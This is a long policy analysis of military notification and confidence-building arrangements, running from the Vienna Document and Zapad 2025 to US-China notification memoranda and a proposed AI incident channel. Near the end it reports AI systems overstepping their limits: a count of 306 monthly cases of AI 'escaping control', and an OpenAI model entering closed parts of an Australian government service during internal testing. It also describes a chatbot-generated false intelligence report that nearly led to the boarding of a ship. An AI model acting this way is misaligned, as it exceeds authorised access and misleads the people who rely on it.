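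Embassy Life's *Response of the official representative of the Russian Foreign Ministry* gives Russia's position in translation. The ministry denied that Russia was doing anything "unusual" near Ukraine and said there were therefore no grounds for the procedure. It accused Ukraine of trying to distract attention from its own troops. In a second letter, on 14 February, Russia said it was not conducting any significant military activity that it had to report. Its chief delegate, Konstantin Gavrilov, told TASS that Russia would not attend the consultations.

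Forty-four states came to those consultations. At the joint meeting on 18 February, which Russia also boycotted, Ukraine estimated that between 126,500 and 150,000 Russian troops were near its border and in Crimea, with more than 1,800 tanks. These figures are in the record of the OSCE's *85th (Special) Joint Meeting of the Permanent Council* (2022). Even the lower estimate is fourteen times the threshold for notice of an exercise. Russia had said that some units had finished exercising and were going home, but Ukraine and Canada replied that they saw more troops arriving. Russia invaded on 24 February.

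Belarus was more forthcoming. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had asked it to explain Union Resolve, a joint exercise with Russia that brought Russian troops into the country. Belarus answered in writing, attended a meeting on 14 February and invited Lithuania and Latvia to observe. It said that the exercise was too small to require notice and that it had supplied information voluntarily. In a statement published by the OSCE (2022), Lithuania welcomed Belarus's willingness to talk but found its answers unsatisfactory.

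The claim that Union Resolve was too small to reach the thresholds for exercises looks very doubtful. Arms Control Today's *Belarus, Russia Practice Nuclear Operations* reports that nearly 30,000 Russian troops were in Belarus for exercises that masked preparations for the invasion of Ukraine. The claim was also irrelevant, because the crisis procedure applies to unusual activity whether or not it reaches those thresholds. Belarus followed the procedure, but the troops it hosted still joined the attack.

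The procedure did at least make Russia deny in writing, ten days before the invasion, that any significant military activity was taking place, and it gave 44 governments an occasion to compare what they knew. It also showed that Russia would not offer even a cover story detailed enough to check. But its refusal to answer in 2022 was weaker evidence of a coming invasion than it might have been, because Russia had also refused in April 2021 and had not invaded then. Analysts who remembered that had some reason to expect another false alarm, much as Israeli officers did in October 1973.

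The joint meeting could not order Russia to do anything, because the OSCE takes decisions by consensus and Russia had warned that it opposed any decision. Ukraine predicted there that Russia would ignore the meeting's recommendations, as it had ignored those of April 2021.

### How the exchange broke down

Russia made its break with the document permanent in March 2022, according to the German Federal Foreign Office, though it did not formally renounce it. That August, Shoigu said the document was still formally in force but that there was no prospect of anyone carrying it out. He argued that when the parties do not trust each other, verification simply becomes a source of intelligence.

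Russia also withheld the data on its armed forces for 2023. In a letter that Rosa Hernández obtained, Gavrilov explained that the Czech Republic had suspended its commitments towards Russia and that Ukraine would not take part in the exchange. Any Russian data sent to the group would reach both countries. He also accused 29 states of sending some notices late. The United States replied that it was still sending every participating state, including Russia, everything the document required.

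Shoigu's complaint has some merit. A detailed account of where an army's units are and what they can do is much more useful to a wartime enemy than the date of a missile test. This may be one reason why Russia kept notifying the United States of missile launches after it stopped taking part in the Vienna Document. The comparison is imperfect, however, because the Vienna Document covered the troops that were invading Ukraine, and full compliance would have exposed them.

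EU and NATO members, along with Russia, now contribute to the breakdown. Graef notes that their policy of "no business as usual" excludes inspections in Russia and Belarus. Nobody has used the crisis procedure during the war. Graef thinks neutral states could help restart talks, as they did in Madrid, but that any serious revival depends on an end to the fighting.

### Zapad 2025

The first Zapad since the invasion took place from 12 to 16 September 2025. Belarus originally announced that about 13,000 troops would exercise on its territory near the border with NATO. It later moved the exercise further from the border and halved the number of troops. Chatham House's *Zapad 2025* (2025) points out that this removed the obligation to invite observers, and Jamestown Foundation's *Russia and Belarus Decrease Parameters of Zapad 2025 Joint Military Exercise* notes that the new figure was also below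 the threshold for giving notice.

Belarus invited every OSCE state anyway. According to Bushuev, officials from 23 countries came, including the United States, Hungary and Turkey. Poland, Lithuania and Latvia declined. Russia had likewise refused to observe Norway's exercise in 2022 (The Barents Observer, *Russia will not observe Cold Response NATO exercise*, 2022). Bushuev described observers only in Belarus, although most of the troops were probably in Russia.

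The published figures are very far apart.

| Source of the figure | Troops in Zapad 2025 | Part of the exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Belarus, first announcement | About 13,000 | Belarus |
| Belarus, after the reduction | About half as many | Belarus |
| Lithuanian intelligence | 8,000 | Belarus |
| Lithuanian intelligence | 30,000 | Belarus and Russia |
| President Putin | 100,000 | Belarus and Russia |

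OSW's *A moderate demonstration of power* (2025) splits the Lithuanian figure for Belarus into 6,000 Belarusians and 2,000 Russians. Putin announced the total of 100,000 while watching the exercise at a Russian training ground. PISM's *Zapad 2025*, an analysis from a Polish research institute, suggests that this number was deliberate manipulation, since an exercise of that size would have looked impressive while much of the Russian army was fighting in Ukraine.

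In a speech a week later, Bushuev said the NATO exercises, with 60,000 people, were almost ten times larger than the Russian and Belarusian manoeuvres. That implies a total of little more than 6,000 for the manoeuvres, which is hard to reconcile with Putin's number, though Bushuev may have been counting only the Belarusian part. Russian officials thus gave a large number to look strong and a small one to make NATO look threatening. Without inspectors in Russia, other governments had to rely on their own intelligence to judge which number was right.

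Belarus's smaller exercise and open invitation offered some reassurance, because a country about to join an attack would be unlikely to move its exercise away from the border and bring American officers to watch. But the invitation was voluntary, and Belarus could have withdrawn it. The Vienna Document was meant to keep neighbours from having to depend on such gestures.

### Notice and inspection in 2026

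Western governments have continued to announce their exercises to Russia. Norway sent Russia a detailed written overview of Cold Response 2026 in November 2025, four months before the exercise began. Norwegian diplomats also explained it in person in Moscow and Vienna. Norway invited observers, although it was not obliged to, and seven came from Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Moldova and Serbia.

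Russia does not reciprocate the detailed notices and inspections that the document calls for, and describes its conduct as a countermeasure. Bushuev cited Estonia, France, Germany and the Netherlands, which openly refuse to invite Russians on some visits to military sites. The German Federal Foreign Office reported in December 2025 that the rest of the OSCE area still carries out many inspections and visits, although Armenia and Azerbaijan take only a limited part. The system therefore works best among states that have little reason to fear each other.

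Norway still gains something from giving notice if Russia does not, because it does not want Russian commanders to misread an exercise with 25,000 allied troops in the far north. Norway gives up some surprise, but an exercise of that size would be very hard to hide.

### Nuclear exercises and Able Archer

The thresholds for exercises are set in numbers of troops and heavy weapons, so an exercise that takes place mainly in headquarters falls below them. NATO held such an exercise, Able Archer 83, in November 1983. NATO staffs practised the procedures for requesting and ordering the use of nuclear weapons.

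The timing was bad because the Soviet Union had shot down a South Korean airliner in September, the first new American medium-range missiles were about to arrive in West Germany, and Soviet intelligence officers abroad had been ordered to look for signs of a surprise nuclear attack. During the exercise, Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland raised their readiness. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who was spying for Britain, reported that Moscow had sent its stations an urgent but mistaken message about an alert at American bases. In 1990 a US presidential advisory board reviewed the intelligence and concluded that the United States might unknowingly have brought relations with the Soviet Union close to disaster.

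Other analysts have doubted this from the start. American intelligence agencies judged in a May 1984 estimate that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of imminent war. The historian Simon Miles, who worked in the archives of former Warsaw Pact countries, argued in 2020 that Soviet and allied intelligence recognised Able Archer as an exercise and never expected it to turn into an attack. The alert among the air units is evidence of concern, but it does not show that anyone in the Kremlin was close to ordering a strike, because commanders can take precautions against something they think very unlikely.

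If Miles's account is right, the Soviet side already had the information a notice would have contained. A notice might have helped less than it seems even if the advisory board is right, because Soviet officers who feared a surprise attack expected it to come under cover of an exercise. They would have needed some way to check that NATO was only practising, and satellites can observe little of a headquarters exercise.

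The United States and the Soviet Union signed the narrower *Agreement on Reciprocal Advance Notification of Major Strategic Exercises* in 1989. Each side must give at least 14 days' notice of one major exercise of its strategic forces each calendar year. The exercise must include heavy bombers, which are easy to see when they leave their bases in large numbers. They send this notice through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. The agreement took effect on 1 January 1990 and has no expiry date, but either side can leave with 12 months' written notice.

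This agreement would not have covered Able Archer, which was a headquarters exercise held by an alliance. Oddly, it also lets a country that holds two large bomber exercises in a year announce only one of them.

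## Notification agreements with China

No agreement requires the United States or China to notify the other before it tests a missile or holds a large exercise. China has agreed to give such notice to Russia and India, so it does not object to prior notification in principle. With the United States, it has agreed only to regular consultations, rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft, and voluntary exchanges of information.

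### Consultations since 1998

China built an ocean-going navy much later than the United States, and encounters at sea between the two became a problem only in the 1980s. The problem grew worse in the 1990s as China pressed its claims to Taiwan and the South China Sea. In January 1998 the two defence ministries signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement. China refused to use the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement as a model, arguing, according to Alberque and colleagues, that such an agreement implied a hostility that did not exist between the two countries.

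The 1998 agreement requires the United States and China to meet once a year, with working groups in between and special meetings when needed. In some years they have held as many as 40 meetings under it. Both sides must approve the agenda, and they keep the discussions confidential. The agreement doesn't set rules for captains or require either side to warn of live firing.

The two militaries added a telephone link in 2008. Except in an emergency, either side must request a call 48 hours ahead. Many attempts to use the link have failed, partly because the Communist Party insists on political control over direct contact with the United States. China first initiated a call in 2019.

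### The 2014 memorandum on notification

In 2013 President Xi Jinping proposed that the U.S. and Chinese militaries negotiate confidence-building measures. Ten rounds of talks produced two memoranda, which Xi and President Obama announced in November 2014. One of them, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding on Notification of Major Military Activities*, does not require either side to announce exercises or troop movements, despite its title. It does not define a major military activity or set a general lead time. The two sides exchange information voluntarily, and either can end the arrangement by writing to the other.

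Under the first annex, each side may brief the other on its speeches, defence white papers and strategy documents, sometimes before it publishes them. Under the second, a host that wants the other side to observe an exercise should send the invitation at least eight weeks ahead. That is longer than the six weeks' notice in the Vienna Document, but the host does not have to invite anyone or disclose the exercise. Colonels from both sides are supposed to meet every year to compare lists of the notifications they have sent.

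The negotiators meant the memorandum to be a beginning, and it provides for further annexes. In 2015 the two sides added one on using the telephone link to report a military crisis, but they could not agree on one for missile launches. CSIS's *In Confidence Will We Know If US China CBMs Are Working* reports that the United States pressed for a missile launch annex, while some Chinese officers said privately that China wanted notice of American arms sales to Taiwan. Neither government accepted the other's request.

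The two requests served different purposes. Nobody would mistake an arms sale for an incoming attack, so notice of one would mainly give Beijing more time to campaign against it. But Chinese officers may well consider arms for Taiwan more dangerous than an American test missile, and they had little reason to grant Washington's main request if Washington refused theirs.

CSIS also explains why outsiders cannot judge how well the memorandum works. Participation is voluntary, so they cannot assume that the two sides are sending notices. They cannot check either, because neither side may show the other's notices to third parties without permission. Even other agencies of the same government may not see detailed assessments.

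### Rules for ships and aircraft that meet

In April 2014 the Western Pacific Naval Symposium, a forum that includes the US and Chinese navies, adopted the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea. The code gives captains a common set of signals, many of them from the US-Soviet agreement of 1972. It is voluntary and does not cover encounters between aircraft. Captains use the signals to tell nearby ships what their own vessels are doing, but governments get no advance notice.

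The second memorandum of November 2014 applies the code and the international rules for avoiding collisions to American and Chinese forces. A supplement of September 2015, published by the USC US-China Institute, added rules for encounters between aircraft. Together these texts cover much of what the 1972 agreement covers. China thus accepted much of what it had refused in 1998, once the rules came from multilateral texts and no longer had a name associated with the Cold War.

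In *A Good Beginning, But Only Halfway Done*, Zhou Bo (2015), a fellow of the Chinese military's science academy, welcomed the memorandum as a great effort by both sides. He thought it put the two militaries on equal terms, although China's lagged well behind. The National Interest's *MOUs* describes a more one-sided American aim of bringing China into a "rules-based" maritime order and making its military more transparent.

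China does not apply the code to its coast guard, and it refuses to apply the code or the memorandum in waters where it claims sovereignty, which include much of the South China Sea. CSIS had suggested that the best sign of success would be few reports of dangerous encounters. The rules have done badly by that test, since Alberque and colleagues report a steep rise over the past decade in incidents that Chinese ships and aircraft started.

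China opposes applying rules for close encounters near its coast because, its officials argue, such rules legitimise American surveillance there. If China agrees on how its pilots should approach a reconnaissance aircraft, it seems to accept that the aircraft is allowed to be there. Safer encounters might also encourage the United States to send more aircraft. In its 2025 white paper on arms control, China calls for crisis prevention and condemns those who create crises while asking others to reduce risks. On this view, the United States could end the danger by staying away from China's coast.

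The United States replies that the high seas and the air above them are open to everyone. China maintains that foreign warships may not enter its exclusive economic zone, which extends up to 200 nautical miles from the coast, but few other countries accept this reading of the law of the sea. American forces intend to keep entering the zone, so the United States believes the only open question is whether encounters there will be safe.

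China's position is easier to understand if the danger keeps some American ships and aircraft away, because safety rules would then take away a means of pressure. In 1972, by contrast, the Soviet fleet met the American one in several oceans, so the rules protected crews on both sides far from home. Chinese and American forces meet mostly near China. As the Chinese navy sails farther from home, its crews will have more to gain from such rules.

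### What China promised Russia and India

In most of China's intercontinental missile tests, the missile flies north or north-east, towards Russia. In April 2008 Vladimir Putin told President George W. Bush that Russia was working hard for an agreement on launch notices. China and Russia signed one in Beijing on 13 October 2009.

The agreement between China and Russia covers launches of ballistic missiles with a range of more than 2,000 kilometres, but only in certain directions. China must announce launches to the west, north-west, north and north-east, and Russia must announce launches to the east, north-east, south and south-east. Both must also announce space launches. The notice is due between 30 days and 24 hours before the launch and remains valid for 14 days. It gives the type of vehicle, the launch area, date and time, and, for missiles, the expected impact area. The sender must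 confirm within 48 hours of the launch that it took place. The two countries keep the notices confidential and meet at least once a year to review them.

These terms are more demanding than the 1988 US-Soviet agreement, which requires neither a launch time nor a confirmation. They resemble the system that the United States and Russia designed in 2000 but never started. China probably would not have signed them if its only concern were revealing too much.

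China and Russia could each skip one notice during the first five years of their agreement, and since then each has been able to skip two a year. This exemption makes the agreement easier to sign, but it also makes a missing notice harder to interpret. In the invented example of a country with 20 tests a year, two secret tests would mean that one harmless launch in ten came without a notice. An unannounced launch would then be ten times as suspicious as a launch in a world without notices, rather than fifty times.

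The agreement originally ran for ten years, and in December 2020 the two governments extended it to 16 December 2030. Its directional limits now make less sense, because in 2021 China tested a system that can approach a target from the opposite side of the Earth. Alberque and colleagues point out that this system could strike Russia even if China launched it away from Russia.

China and India also agreed in 1996 to give notice of large military exercises along their disputed border, and a 2005 protocol set how far in advance they must give it.

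| Arrangement | What China must announce in advance | Minimum lead time |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1998 consultation agreement | Nothing | None |
| United States, 2014 notification memorandum | Nothing, though it may share information | None |
| Pacific navies, 2014 code for encounters | Nothing, though ships signal when they meet | None |
| India, 1996 and 2005 | Exercises of 5,000 or more troops near the disputed border | 15 days |
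| Russia, 2009 | Space launches, and missiles with a range above 2,000 km in four directions | 24 hours |

The Indian and Chinese armies had prior notification, limits on troops and regular meetings between commanders, but they still fought a deadly battle in the Galwan Valley in 2020. They disagreed about where the border was, and notification could not settle that dispute.

### The argument that openness favours the stronger side

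China has had far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States, and it protects them by hiding them and moving them by road. Chinese officials argue that openness harms such a force more than a large one. A rival that learned the pattern of its tests might learn how the missiles operate, and could direct satellites and ships to watch each launch. Some officials add that notification should come only as part of wider arms control that addresses the imbalance between arsenals. The Diplomat's *US-China Need a Missile Launch Notification Deal* (2014) reports that Chinese participants in unofficial talks thought China, as the weaker power, was not yet ready for strategic discussions with the United States.

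The United States answers that notice does not limit what any country may build or do, and 40 other governments joined it in saying so in August 2026. That is true, but it does not address the complaint that notices reveal information. A better answer is that a launch notice adds little to what China already discloses. China regularly warns ships and aircraft about missile tests and space launches, and a foreign navy can use those warnings to decide where to look. A launch notice adds that the hazard is a missile, and roughly what kind.

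The argument from weakness has also lost force as China's arsenal has grown. According to Alberque and colleagues, China tested more ballistic missiles in 2021 than the rest of the world combined. They had British government funding and take a harsh view of Chinese motives, but they too conclude that China's opposition is practical and political rather than doctrinal. The agreement with Russia supports this conclusion, because it shows that China can accept detailed notices when it trusts the recipient more or has more to fear from a misunderstanding.

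### Two missiles over the Pacific

On 25 September 2024 China fired an intercontinental missile more than 11,000 kilometres into the Pacific, its first such test over that ocean since 1980. It said it had notified "relevant countries", which press reports identified as the United States, Australia, France, Japan and New Zealand. Public sources are much less clear about how far in advance the notice arrived.

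The Pentagon welcomed the notice as a step in the right direction. French Polynesia was disappointed that nobody had told it, although China had reportedly told France. Alberque and colleagues saw an opportunity for a formal agreement. They also thought China had probably been more open than usual because such a test was so rare and China's neighbours were likely to object.

China tested another missile on 6 July 2026, this time from a submarine. It landed about 300 kilometres east of Tonga, according to Taiwanese sources cited by nonproliferation.eu. Australia, Japan and New Zealand confirmed that they had received notice, but they were still concerned. MarineLink's *China Alarms Other Pacific Powers With Missile Test* (2026) reports that all three had only a short time to prepare. The US State Department complained that its notice came only hours ahead and lacked important details (Frontado,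 *US says China gave only hours’ warning before Pacific submarine missile launch*, 2026). At the Conference on Disarmament in August, the American delegate said that nobody had received more than two hours' notice and that some of the countries concerned had received none.

In the published accounts of his reply, China's disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, did not dispute the two-hour figure. According to China Military's *China rejects US 'political manipulation' over missile test notification* (2026), Li called the notice a gesture of goodwill and said that China was not bound by the Hague Code, which it has not joined. He also accused the United States of neglecting its own duties to notify. The accusation has some basis, given the long American lapse under the Code.

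Li added that China had conducted only three intercontinental missile tests, the fewest of the five recognised nuclear powers. That count matches the known tests over the open Pacific, in 1980, 2024 and 2026. It apparently excludes the tests towards the north and north-east that led Russia to seek its notification agreement with China.

Two hours' notice is enough for a radar crew if the message goes directly to the people on duty, but it is very little if the message has to pass through an embassy and a foreign ministry, as Norway's did in 1995. One possible reason for such short notice is that it leaves other countries little time to send ships and aircraft to observe. A 24-hour minimum would remove that advantage, which may be why China defends its right to choose how much notice it gives.

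American officers could still infer little from an unannounced launch, because China has not promised to announce its next test. Washington's public criticism may not help if Beijing concludes that giving two hours' notice draws as much criticism as giving none. But if nobody criticised late notices, two hours could become the standard.

### How often the talks have stopped

In its 2025 report on China's military, the US Defense Department accused Beijing of using military contacts to punish or reward the United States. Alberque and colleagues' account of the recent record gives this some support.

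- In 2019 China rejected one of two proposed meetings under the 1998 agreement and stopped answering requests for briefings on the encounter rules.
- In 2020 it postponed another security dialogue indefinitely as tension over Taiwan grew.
- In 2021 it cancelled the working group on crisis communication and indefinitely postponed the talks under the 1998 agreement.
- In August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, it cut off defence contacts. The two sides managed two calls on the telephone link, but China refused other senior contact until Xi met President Biden in November 2023.

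China has treated Japan similarly. The two countries agreed on a military hotline in 2010, but their talks stopped in 2012 over disputed islands, and the hotline was not ready until 2023.

The United States has also suspended military contacts, as it did in 1989 after the Tiananmen crackdown, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Military Contacts* (2015). But China has initiated most of the interruptions since 2019, and they have tended to come when relations were worst, which leaves the channels with little value in a crisis.

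The talks resumed in 2024, and the leaders gave them new support when Xi visited Washington in September 2026. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that the two militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that China's one-page statement gave few details. The governments also agreed on the channel for AI incidents. Neither account mentions a duty to announce launches or exercises in advance.

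Officers then met twice in November. The working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026). The annual meeting under the 1998 agreement ended in Shanghai on 20 November, and Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that the two sides settled the topics for a working group in 2027. The memorandum was moving slowly, which the Russian magazine Profile, citing the South China Morning Post, blamed in mid-November on disagreements within the US administration.

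### A regime that needs both capitals

China gives warnings to ships and aircraft more readily than other kinds of notice. These warnings protect its own tests from stray traffic, and they go out through international systems that China belongs to, without a meeting between defence officials. Notices between Beijing and Washington would probably last longer if a technical office sent them as routine, as the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers do for Washington and Moscow. Alberque and colleagues recommend discussing similar centres with China. Beijing could still order such an office to stop, but it would then give up a routine service that it also receives, rather than just cancel a meeting.

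The experience of the United States and China since 2014 suggests that voluntary notices are hard to tighten later. The two countries added annexes within a year but never agreed on one for missile launches. China's agreement with Russia came about differently, because Russia saw Chinese missiles flying towards it and pressed for years for a binding text.

The United States and China have had less reason to negotiate over notification, because American missile tests in the Pacific do not threaten Chinese territory and China seldom fires missiles eastwards. This may be changing. China's tests in 2024 and 2026 gave the United States more reason to want notice, and China is building its own early-warning system, so its officers will increasingly have to interpret American launches within minutes.

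Both governments would likewise have to fear misreading each other's AI activity more than revealing their own. If Chinese leaders believed they were behind in AI, they could repeat the argument that openness favours the stronger side. They might also ask for something unrelated in return, as their officers did with Taiwan. The existing memoranda would be poorly suited to such notices, because only the two defence ministries may carry them out, and companies and civilian agencies would hold much of the information about a training run.

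## What governments have agreed and researchers have proposed for AI

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed on a channel for incident alerts. They have not published a threshold for an alert, a procedure for handling one or a plan for staffing the channel. No public text requires either government to tell the other before its developers train or deploy a model.

### From a notification mechanism to a communication channel

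On 20 September, days before Xi's visit to the White House, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Bessent then told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. He was describing incident alerts rather than prior notification, though the name could suggest either. The headline *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) credits both countries with the proposal, but the article attributes it to the United States alone.

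Chinese officials were more guarded. The state news agency mentioned only issues "relating to AI". When reporters asked about the mechanism, the foreign ministry referred them to the responsible departments, and the commerce ministry confirmed only that the two sides had held a first formal discussion of AI. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site, reports these responses and adds that the US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, said the hotline was still a concept.

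Both governments published the results of the summit on 26 September. The American text is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes the fact sheet's wording on AI, and Huxiu reproduces the Chinese foreign ministry's three sentences on the subject.

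| Subject | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence", or SI | Artificial intelligence |
| Regular talks | An SI dialogue on risks and benefits | An AI dialogue on risks and benefits |
| Next session | By November | In November |
| Incidents | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A communication channel for AI incidents |

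The commitments are almost identical, and neither requires much. In both versions, Bessent's notification mechanism has become a communication channel, which is a weaker term. A notification mechanism would at least suggest a duty to report, but governments may leave a channel unused, as Washington and Moscow did before the 1967 war.

The two texts differ most clearly in what they call the technology. Trump had told the United Nations on 22 September that American documents would call AI "super intelligence", because "artificial" made the intelligence sound fake. The White House presented this as a term both leaders had agreed to use, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry said it respected the American term but kept using its own. The difference doesn't matter if "super intelligence" is just another name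 for AI, but if American officials later read it as covering only the most advanced systems, an accident with an ordinary chatbot would fall under the Chinese text and not the American one.

The Treasury leads on the American side, although the State Department would normally handle such a subject, and the AI dialogue is part of wider trade talks. The link to trade could be a weakness, since launch notices between Washington and Moscow have lasted partly because they did not depend on agreement about anything else. So far the two governments have kept other disputes from stopping the AI talks. On 8 September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "distillation", training a model on the answers of a rival's model, and the talks went ahead anyway. The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, kept controls on chip exports off the agenda. In November the Commerce Department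 tightened those controls, and the leaders still met three days later. This record is encouraging, but it covers about ten weeks in which both leaders wanted good relations. An earlier official dialogue on AI opened in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden, and then stalled.

### What Bessent described and Shenzhen left open

Bessent gave a fuller account in a speech in New York on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the United States and China to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also said they had agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems".

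Prior notification has the same aim, but exchanging testing methods does not give advance notice. A Chinese official could learn exactly how American developers test a model for dangerous abilities and still not know that a new one is coming out next week. China also has not publicly accepted this agenda. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the Chinese summary of the September agreement did not list testing before release or human authority over decisions.

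The same article quotes Christopher LaRoche, who wrote about the channel for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. He warned that the two countries have no shared criteria for when an incident calls for an alert and no common understanding of how to respond, so one of them could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested starting with small exchanges of non-sensitive technical information.

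American press reports, as Huxiu summarises them, suggest that the channel would carry only incidents that could seriously threaten national security, such as a system out of control, a leak of dangerous technology, an attack on critical infrastructure or anything involving nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Without a high threshold, each government would receive so many reports that it would soon stop reading them. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, counted 306 cases of AI systems escaping control in July, or about ten a day, and most did no real damage.

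Nobody has said who decides which incidents are serious enough to report. The Huxiu commentator thinks China fears that the United States will write the definition by itself. A one-sided definition would also make the absence of an alert hard to interpret. Suppose an American company's model breaks into a Chinese power utility and no alert arrives. Washington might not know about the break-in, might consider it too minor to report, or might have ordered it. Chinese officials would have little basis for ruling out any of these explanations, because the United States has never promised to report such an event.

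OpenAI disclosed that in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of its models entered parts of an Australian government statistics service that were closed to the public. The company found no evidence that the model had reached records about individual patients. If the service had been Chinese, American officials would first have had to learn of the break-in from the company, then decide whether it was a serious incident despite causing no known harm. The model was still internal to OpenAI at the time, so a rule that covered only public releases would not have applied.

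Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI and discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to a news digest, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without a human involved. This agreement limits what armed forces may do but does not require either side to announce anything. It is broader than what Xi and Biden affirmed in November 2024, which was human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. How much it restricts armed forces depends largely on which operations count as major, and on whether an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in ten seconds counts as taking part.

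Bessent mentioned neither the incident channel nor the AI dialogue session due that month in his account, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) reported on 28 November, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither government had explained how the military understanding would work. The leaders' next chance to fill these gaps is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

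### The Chinese ship that US forces nearly boarded

Two days before Bessent announced his proposal, CNN reported a mistake of the kind that worries both governments. In spring 2026, during the American war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) says that the report caused immediate alarm and that the military began planning to intercept the ship.

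Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, describes the rest of CNN's account. An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and reached a false conclusion about the cargo. The analyst then used AI to turn the finding into a report in the standard format, which apparently made it look like ordinary, well-founded intelligence. Officials re-examined the underlying evidence and called off the operation when military aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board.

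The story rests on four anonymous sources, only two of whom described the boarding party. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. It also did not specify where the ship was going, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Huxiu's commentary gives the destination as Iran, but without evidence.

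One source told CNN that the episode "almost started a war", which may be an overstatement. In 1993 the United States alleged that another Chinese ship, the Yinhe, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none. China was furious, but the dispute stayed diplomatic. A forced boarding by armed troops during a war would have been considerably more dangerous than an agreed search in port, but still well short of war with China.

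Notice of training runs or deployments would not have helped here, because the error came from how an analyst used a chatbot and how few people checked the result. A second review of the evidence within the American military prevented the boarding. CNN found no single standard in the military and intelligence agencies for verifying what AI systems produce, so the next false report may not be reviewed again.

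An incident alert could have helped if the boarding had gone ahead. Chinese leaders would have seen American troops seize a Chinese ship on an accusation they knew to be false, and they might well have taken it for a deliberate provocation. A prompt admission that the accusation came from a chatbot's mistake would have given them another explanation. But it is doubtful that Washington would have sent one, because it would have had to admit an embarrassing failure in the middle of a war. Even in peacetime, India took two days to admit its accidental missile launch. There is also no public sign that the United States told China about the near miss. When reporters asked the Chinese foreign ministry about the CNN story, a spokesperson claimed not to know about it.

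Huxiu's commentator suspects from the timing that the ship led to the channel. CNN published the story about the ship on 18 September, the talks took place on the 20th and the agreement followed on the 26th. Neither government has linked the ship to the channel. The American government had known about the ship since the spring, so the date of CNN's story is weak evidence of the government's motives. Experts had also publicly called for an AI hotline by 17 September, before the story appeared.

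### Proposals for talks, rules and incident sharing

Researchers were proposing confidence-building measures for military AI before chatbots were in wide use. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggested an agreement on incidents between autonomous vehicles, modelled on the 1972 agreement between the American and Soviet navies. They also discussed marking autonomous vehicles, keeping them out of certain areas, and keeping nuclear launches under strict human control. The same year, Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argued that the United States should lead on such measures.

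Their main concern was an encounter between machines, or between a machine and a crew. A captain who sees a crewed ship turn sharply can radio its captain to ask why. If the other vessel has no crew, the captain cannot tell whether its commanders ordered the turn or its software made an error. Under such an agreement, armed forces would settle the rules of behaviour beforehand and discuss violations afterwards. They would not announce that a developer was about to train a model. In 2021, few people thought a rival might fear that.

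The 2023 OpenAI and Berkeley workshop extended the discussion to the most capable general models. Its participants proposed hotlines, incident sharing, system cards, methods of marking AI-produced content, joint exercises, and the sharing of test data and results. Of these, system cards come closest to a notice of deployment, because they describe a model's abilities, limits and test results, and governments and everyone else can read them. But developers normally publish them on the day of release, so they give no advance notice, and a model that stays inside the company may never get one.

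In September 2026 a group of American and Chinese security experts made proposals closer to nuclear diplomacy. Their work helps inform official discussions, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). They fear that an AI system might interfere with a nuclear command network or launch a military cyber operation, leaving the targeted government only minutes to decide whether its rival had attacked. The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* reports that they proposed putting nuclear systems off limits, requiring human control over major cyberattacks, and opening a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI. Only the hotline would carry alerts, since the other two measures are restraints.

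The experts' scenario resembles the Norwegian rocket incident much more than a training run does. But if the AI system acted without orders, nobody could have given advance notice. The incident channel as published also does not require immediate reporting, whereas the 1971 agreement does for nuclear accidents.

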